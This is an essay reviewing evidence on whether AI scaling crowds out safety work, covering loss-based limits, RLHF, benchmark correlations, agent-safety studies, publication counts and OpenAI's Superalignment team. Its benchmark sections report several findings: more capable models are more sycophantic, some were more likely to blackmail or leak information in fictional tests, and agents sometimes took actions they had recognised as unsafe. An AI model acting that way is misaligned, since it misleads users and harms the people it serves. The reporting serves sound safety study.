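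OpenAI's chief scientist offered something more specific to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining loss, the prediction error of its models after their first stage of training. For a passage of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on this and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

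OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models on code held out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out data.

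In December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't capture what a model learns during reinforcement learning. That omission is serious because most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's data show little difference in loss between the two models, even though they were released almost three years apart.

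*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimated how much a cap on loss could slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If frontier models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into the kinds of training that the cap didn't restrict.

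A limit on the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities would also cover later training. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wanted a definition that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their work. They exempt some safety and product work, because the simplest rule, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would prevent companies from using the remaining compute for safety. They accept that their rule will sometimes count harmless work as capabilities work.

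### What rivals would have to verify

A company that keeps such an agreement needs to know that its rivals are keeping it too. What it would have to check depends on the proposal.

| Agreement | What rivals would need to verify |
|---|---|
| A limit on pretraining loss | The loss of every large model, including unreleased ones, on text that no developer had used for training |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | How much research AI systems do, how fast it advances, and whether people can stop the agents |
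| A limit on compute for capabilities | How many chips each company uses and what each large job is for |
| A halt until safety improves | Whether a model has reached the agreed danger level, and whether the developer has met the conditions for continuing |

Even comparing models' losses takes some care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. In a reply, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily raise its measured loss while barely harming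 the abilities it cares about.

A developer can disguise the purpose of its compute more easily than the total amount it uses. Rivals would have to look at a whole company rather than one model because, as OpenAI's experience with Astra shows, researchers soon found other uses for most of the computing power that the restrictions had freed.

Verification also involves sharing the kind of information that makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But Armstrong and colleagues also recognised that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

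Outside evaluators could ease this conflict by inspecting a company's records and telling its rivals only whether it had crossed a limit. That might also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors exchanging sensitive data. But the rivals would have to trust the evaluators. Mills reports doubts about the evaluators' independence because some have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders.

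## Can scaling help safety and fairness work instead?

Defenders of scaling think capabilities work makes safety and fairness work easier. If they are right, g is negative in the multitask model. Few companies have a larger stake in this claim than Anthropic, which cites the need to study safety on frontier models as a major reason it exists.

### Studying problems on the models that have them

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists four reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Researchers also need to know how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be dangerous, people will want evidence from those models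 before they believe it.

Some of this work requires more than ordinary customer access, because researchers need the model itself to examine its inner workings or retrain it. *The Checklist*, an Anthropic insider's plan for the company's safety work, therefore treats a shortage of compute or a botched training run as a threat to safety research.

The argument is right about only some safety research. In the same 2023 document, Anthropic described early successes in interpreting small language models. It also planned to study traits such as deception by training them into models too weak to be dangerous, and said it wouldn't do this with models capable of serious harm.

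The argument is also a better reason to have a frontier model than to build the next one, because a safety team could learn a great deal from another year with the current model. In September 2026, Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). Three and a half years of access to frontier models had not brought the company close to a solution, while the models had improved enormously, though the company might know even less without that access.

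### Paying for the work

Capable models earn money that pays for researchers and chips. A large company can also move capabilities researchers to safety work, which a small charity can't do because it has none. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, is highly critical of Anthropic, where he led a research infrastructure team, but credits it with recently moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

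How much this helps safety depends on what else the money funds. If Anthropic grew while keeping safety at July's estimated 6 percent of research and development compute, each extra hour of chip time for safety would come with almost 16 extra hours for other research. That would be fine if safety researchers had a fixed list of problems, since they would eventually get through it, but much less reassuring if the other research kept creating new problems.

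### Feedback training as safety work and product work

Customers also want models that do what they ask, so the market might reward developers for at least some safety work. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and estimates the chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B as

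P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Paul Christiano began working on the method at OpenAI in 2017 as safety research. He wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. He hoped that once that worked, researchers could move on to the harder problem of supervising systems whose actions people can't judge without help.

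Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned out to be extremely useful for making products. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion parameters. The essay also quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying of his company's experience, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

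Both sides of this debate cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anthropic counts it as safety research because later safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, built on it. The company also hoped that developers would invest more in safety once they saw that safety work made their models more valuable. *What just happened?* argues that a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done much the same engineering.

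Greater capability helped the safety method work, but the wish to do safety research was also one of the reasons for scaling. According to the essay, Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues at OpenAI struggled to get language models to follow instructions, so they made the models stronger. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He went on to lead the scaling of GPT-3.

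People disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023. Oliver Habryka replied there that ChatGPT had helped capabilities research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano pointed out that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of Habryka's own estimate of total AI investment that year. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have done about as well.

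Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, was evidence against that last claim. It behaved so erratically that he called it "economically unviable", and he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But that belief rested on another commenter's guess, and the figures for money and weeks are also guesses.

RLHF is a case where safety and capabilities work help each other. In the multitask model, it lowered g but also raised a, the reward for capabilities work, because a large model that follows instructions is worth far more than one that doesn't. The training also rewards whatever the person comparing answers likes, which may include a mistake they didn't notice.

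### Whether capable models do better on safety tests

Anthropic argued in 2023 that larger models should represent human values more accurately and learn them more easily. It had also found that models could reduce bias and stereotyping when instructed to. If that holds generally, scaling helps fairness work as well as safety work.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put these in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then gave them the set of weights, PC₁, that best separated the models from one another. The capabilities score of model i is the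 weighted sum of its results:

Capabilities score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the older and smaller Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Correlations range from 100 percent, for the same order, to −100 percent, for the reverse order. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. In the results selected here, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

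| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text contains the answer | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
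| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't contain the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks in the full study correlated closely with capability. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

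Results on BBQ, a fairness benchmark, depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In one version, the text contains the answer, so a model can do well just by reading carefully. Greater capability didn't help with the other version, where the text leaves the answer out and the model has to say that it can't tell. BBQ includes the questions with answers in the text as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a measure of safety.

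The choice of formula can affect how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that gives every answer with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one for which both figures are 60 percent. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, respectively, because the score also rewards accuracy. Among the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation.

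Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress. A developer could disband its safety team, train a bigger model, and truthfully report better results on the ETHICS and TruthfulQA benchmarks. Rising scores on such benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that scaling isn't crowding out safety work.

The same correlations can also support scaling. If a benchmark measures something that matters and scores rise with capability, then bigger models are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept this, and advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that scaling won't solve. By their numbers, researchers' time would be better spent on jailbreaks and sycophancy than on common misconceptions.

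The study's correlations can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of safety training, which the developers of the best models may also do more of. The biosecurity result is almost inevitable, since models lose points on the benchmark for knowing hazardous facts, and more capable models know more facts. The models tested were also far weaker than those of 2026 and mostly answered questions, whereas many current models work as agents that use tools and take actions.

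### Conflicting results from agents

Later tests of agents give mixed results on whether capability improves safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable computer-using agents were generally safer, especially among proprietary models, though its safety rate excluded attempts in which the agent failed to carry out the task. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little connection between general capability and how readily models take dangerous actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and also among the most likely to take such actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less likely to do so.

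Several other studies found that more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). In several benchmarks, agents also took actions they had recognised as unsafe, which fits the gap that Ren and colleagues found between knowing about ethics and acting on it.

Some of this disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents' actions and label each record safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

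F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Since π is 0.527 in R-Judge, this useless program gets an F1 of 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. Models' F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but their ability to recognise safe records as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Someone could therefore conclude from R-Judge that safety depends heavily on capability or hardly at all, based on which measure they used.

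Small samples were a further problem. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. They also found that more capable models were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). That is worrying, but this correlation could also easily change with more models.

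These results don't support a general rule that scaling makes models safer or more dangerous. The contrast between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet suggests that safety depends a lot on what developers do with a capable model, and therefore on how much effort they put into making it safe.

### Using AI to do safety research

Capable models might do some safety work themselves. Anthropic argued in 2023 that models that are more honest and more open to correction could help with alignment research, the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If models can do the work of many researchers, a shortage of safety staff matters less.

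*What just happened?* objects that training a model to do alignment research is very similar to training it to do capabilities research. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, developers would have done as much safety research as before by the time they reached any given level of capability, but they would get there in a tenth of the time. Legislators, courts and outside researchers who still worked at human speed would have much less time to react.

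So automation closes the gap only if it speeds up safety work more than capabilities work, or if companies give safety a larger share of the AI labour. Safety work seems unlikely to speed up more, because AI systems are easiest to train on tasks with a clear measure of success, which safety work often lacks. But companies could choose to give safety a larger share at any time.

### A careful company at the front

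The last argument for scaling is that if others will build powerful AI anyway, the world may be better off with a careful company among the leaders, where it can set standards and advise governments. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as deeply flawed, but grants that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

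In 2023, Anthropic described working at the frontier as a balancing act and said it generally didn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. It had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude only after the gap with public models had narrowed. It also planned to commit not to build models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards.

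Zarkesh published his open letter on November 26, 2026, about three months after leaving Anthropic. He had joined in October 2024, and left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He thinks its leaders and staff sincerely want to do good, and that the problem starts with those good intentions. When people believe their company is more responsible than its rivals, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and compromising on safety to stay ahead becomes easier to justify.

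In his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Along the way, it dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. He believes the company sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models whose outputs they could train on (distillation).

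He also describes an incentive to think badly of competitors. The more Anthropic trusts OpenAI, the less it can justify racing OpenAI on safety grounds. In the race model, this would mean that enmity grows because a company needs a reason to race, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assumed that enmity was fixed.

The letter is one former employee's testimony, and it can't establish how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. Zarkesh also credits the company for costly decisions, including delaying its next frontier pretraining run. But the change in Anthropic's commitments is documented, and it went in the direction we would expect if his argument were right.

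Setting a good example may not be enough to change rivals' behaviour either. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's standards will have little effect on other companies without trust and cooperation. A lead could still give a lab more time for safety research, but CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

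The value of a careful leader also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that Anthropic looks great if its current approaches can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if they can't. The blogger So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology on the grounds that others would do it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

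Zarkesh saw OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining losses as an opportunity to do that, and called it "a true olive branch". He worried that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against any shared limit that threatened its position. Anthropic's December warning about basing a limit on loss was technically sound, but it may also have suited the company commercially. Zarkesh doubted that even Anthropic could easily tell its technical motives from its commercial ones.

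## What do publication counts and budgets show?

The most direct comparison found that the companies that scale AI the most devote a larger share of their published research to safety than universities do. If scaling crowded out safety work in the simplest way, the companies' share would be smaller.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness" to find work on safety and reliability. This category included fairness, privacy and transparency. They then used a language model to check the results, which left 1,178 papers.

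Many papers had authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got half a paper. On that basis, the totals were:

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI papers | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
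| Safety and reliability share | 16.7% | 12.2% |

Without dividing the credit, these shares are 15.1 percent for companies and 11.5 percent for universities. The study's "All Generative AI" row leaves out the safety papers, so using it as the total would wrongly give 20 and 14 percent.

Companies have the higher share either way, which counts against the simple claim. But the company figure mostly reflects Google DeepMind, which accounts for 63 percent of the company papers. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for only 8 percent. The shares also pool more than five years of research, so they can't show whether safety's share was rising or falling.

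Strauss and colleagues were more worried about which risks the companies studied. They searched the whole collection for words linked to eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 67 company papers (4 percent) and 217 university papers (6 percent) matched. Six company papers dealt with behaviour such as flattering or persuading users, and none dealt with users becoming addicted to a chatbot or forming a relationship with one.

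The true number of safety papers on high-risk uses could be higher or lower, because the keyword search was crude. It looked for medical papers using words such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could have missed a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. It also picked up papers that had little to do with safety. For example, only 18 percent of the finance papers it found were about safety or reliability.

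Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, and report that company research on bias has declined. Commercial pressure can't fully explain the 4 percent, since the figure for universities is only 6 percent. Academics are also limited because companies hold the records of how people use their products.

### Safety's share of the field

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to count papers on responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related work. It covered six leading conferences, two of which specialise in ethics and fairness. The count rose from 329 papers in 2019 to 992 in 2023, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025.

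That is more than a fourfold increase in six years, but the conferences were growing about as fast. Responsible AI made up about 8 percent of accepted papers at the four general conferences in 2025, and that share had been flat since 2019. At one of them, AAAI, the share fell sharply though, from around 13 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025.

The flat total hides some movement between subjects. A paper can count towards more than one of these:

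| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 |

Safety and fairness papers both more than doubled in two years, while papers on transparency and explainability barely increased. If the overall share was flat, the share for explainability and privacy probably fell as the share for safety and fairness rose. But explainability concerns the reasons behind a model's outputs, so these figures are little evidence of whether companies disclose how they built their models.

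Studies that count safety separately show a steep rise. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three of the general conferences since 2019 by title and abstract. Safety's share grew from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes one conference that had not yet taken place. Silva's count of ten conferences, described earlier, also showed a large increase.

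The language model labelled 2,328 papers from 2019 to 2026, or 4.2 percent, as safety research. Nearly half of these were about interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, or about training models to behave as people intend. Both kinds of work can also help developers build better products. Without those papers, the share would be 2.2 percent.

The growth came mostly from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers checked from 2026. This fits the argument that capable models attract people to safety work, since researchers with no previous connection to the field now have systems worth studying. It could also mean that some researchers now describe ordinary work on language models as safety research.

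Safety's share is much smaller across all AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks scientific publishing far beyond the top conferences. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew by 312 percent over that period, but safety still made up only about 2 percent of AI research.

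An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave 2 percent, for 2017 to 2022. The matching figures don't show that the share had stopped growing, because the two periods have five years in common and both figures are rounded. Both are also estimates from a classifier with imperfect training data. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, its researchers labelled the training articles with automatic rules, and accepted rules with a precision as low as 74 percent.

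ETO also found that safety articles had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. There is therefore no clear sign that academics who moved into safety were cited less, although a few highly cited articles could account for much of the difference.

These counts provide no evidence that published safety research has shrunk and little evidence that its share has fallen. The strongest evidence for a falling share is a one-year drop at AAAI, which did not occur at the other general conferences.

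### The safety topics that companies prefer

Companies may still neglect particular kinds of safety work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, and assigned each paper to one topic. They also considered whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

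| Topic | Papers | Company's incentive, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 (39%) | Makes models much more helpful to customers |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Attracts technical staff and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 (13%) | Lets companies sell models for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Helps companies satisfy regulators and claim that models are safe |
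| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | May cause alarm, new regulation or legal liability |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Hard to blame one developer when something goes wrong |

The other eight papers covered honesty, power-seeking and removing dangerous knowledge from models. No paper was mainly about controlling models that might be working against their developers.

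Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three of these topics. Safety by design is the search for ways to build AI that would be safer from the start, perhaps with mathematical proofs of how it will behave. This work is long-term and may not succeed, and the resulting systems might be less capable. Research on interacting systems covers problems such as AI agents colluding with one another.

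"Model organisms" are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to test whether safety methods remove it. A company that does this research may learn how its products could be dangerous, and a court may then be more likely to find the company negligent if those products cause harm.

This pattern fits the multitask model. Companies published the most on human feedback, where safety work and capabilities work help each other, and little on topics that offered them no commercial benefit. The 80 papers can't show that scaling caused this. They also can't show what share of the companies' research went to safety, because Delaney and colleagues didn't count the rest of it. The zero for interacting systems is too low because their search missed relevant work by DeepMind, partly because the titles didn't contain the right words.

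The 2024 figures are now out of date, but the neglected topics remained rare at conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports only 5 papers on model organisms, 9 on control and 45 on interacting systems among the 2,328 safety papers. However, conference papers are a poor measure of newer kinds of safety research, since much of it appears in blog posts, reports and preprints.

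### How secrecy distorts the counts

Counting papers works only if companies publish a steady portion of their research. Suppose a company produces 20 safety papers and 80 capabilities papers a year and publishes them all. If it does the same research the next year but keeps 60 of the capabilities papers secret, safety's share of its publications rises from 20 to 50 percent.

Unpublished research is a serious problem for the comparison between companies and universities. If the five companies had withheld as few as 560 papers' worth of non-safety research over those five years, safety's share of all their research would have been no higher than the universities' 12.2 percent. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies, especially Google DeepMind, had begun to publish less.

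Secrecy can also hide safety work. Delaney and colleagues suspected that companies left some robustness research unpublished because it would help attackers. A company might also keep a safety method secret because the method makes its models more capable.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to track safety's share of each company's research over time by having a language model classify the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share seemed to rise at OpenAI and fall clearly at Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic had put many of its safety posts on a separate website that the search missed. Another objected that Google DeepMind's safety share looks low because it publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, and that none of the three companies publishes most of its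 work on improving its own language models.

So the apparent decline at Anthropic could result from where the company posts its research. Better classification would fix some of these problems, but it can't account for capabilities research that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Staff, money and computing power

Figures on staff, money and computing power should be more useful, because scaling is said to take these resources away from other work. But most of the figures are guesses or cover only a small share of the resources.

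*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on subjects such as policy and advocacy. The author searched for safety organisations, visited their websites and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. For technical work, the guesses were 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

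As one reader objected, the estimate covers only staff at known safety organisations, so it leaves out many academics who do the same work under another name. Another reader, who worked at a centre listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list of technical organisations also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The number of people working on safety has almost certainly grown, but the guesses are too rough to compare that growth with growth in capabilities staff.

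There is no reliable public total for what frontier developers spend on safety, but their spending on scale is easier to see. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's stock-market filing showed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Safety researchers and customers will use some of those machines, so this figure isn't a capabilities budget.

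There is better information about businesses in general, most of which use AI rather than develop it. In a 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 22 percent of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue had budgeted $50 million or more for responsible AI; $50 million is 0.17 percent of $30 billion. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24 to 11 percent in a year, but 48 percent said limited resources or budgets were a main obstacle to putting responsible AI into practice.

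The best figure for computing power is still Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent for safety in one week of July 2026. AI-driven research and development took about twice as much that week, 12 percent of the same pool, according to EconoTimes. The two could overlap if some of the AI systems were doing safety research. Some proposals would require a minimum share for safety, but nobody has shown what the right minimum would be.

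### Growth compared with need

Many experts think safety work is growing too slowly. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, calls for faster investment in safety research to keep pace with the commercial growth of capabilities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) also call funding inadequate in *Expert Survey*, but that was their reason for doing the survey rather than one of its results.

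In one survey, 53 experts assessed which areas of technical research would do most to prevent severe harm, and where an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. All but one identified at least one area that met both conditions. If they were right, more money could have sped up valuable work. But only about a tenth of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated areas in which they had expertise, so they had some reason to be optimistic about what funding could achieve.

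Reported incidents give a rough idea of whether the need for responsible AI work is growing. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a rise of 55 percent, compared with 19 percent for responsible AI papers. The gap could mean that responsible AI work is falling behind, but it could also mean that people used AI more or that journalists paid it more attention.

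A shortfall is still the most plausible form of crowding out, but the case for it rests on expert judgement because none of these figures measures how much work would be enough. Gan's model suggests that more safety work could matter a lot, although the size of the danger is an assumption. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the main scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in the milder one.

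## Have safety teams, testing and security kept pace at frontier developers?

In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", according to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024). Developers rarely attach a number to a safety commitment, so this one is an unusually good test of how safety teams fare when they compete for computing power.

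Six anonymous sources familiar with the OpenAI safety team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

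The promise was also vague. One source said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team that received 1 to 2 percent in any of the first three years would have been on schedule.

Even on a generous reading, the promise would have protected the team less than it seemed to, because it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, that fifth would equal 5 percent of its total compute a year later and about 0.3 percent after three years.

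OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and the company reassigned the remaining members, who numbered about 25. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune (2024) later named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

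Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another source said the team had struggled from the beginning. Office politics may explain part of the shortage, but Sutskever's influence mattered only because chips were scarce and the team needed him to argue for its share.

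Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They said they would focus more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That is a reasonable approach to safety research, but it works only if the company allows enough time for tests.

### Less time for testing

Reports of hurried testing go back to at least 2024. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*, which draws on a Washington Post investigation, cites a source who said OpenAI had planned a launch party for a model before knowing whether it was safe to release.

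In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

Automation can save a lot of time, since a computer can run thousands of set questions overnight. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet, which a tester may find only after weeks of trying things. Developers can therefore run as many tests in fewer days, but they will probably discover fewer unforeseen dangers before release and more afterwards. Competition also explains the reports better than a shortage of chips does, because the testers complained about time.

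### The dispute over the preparedness team

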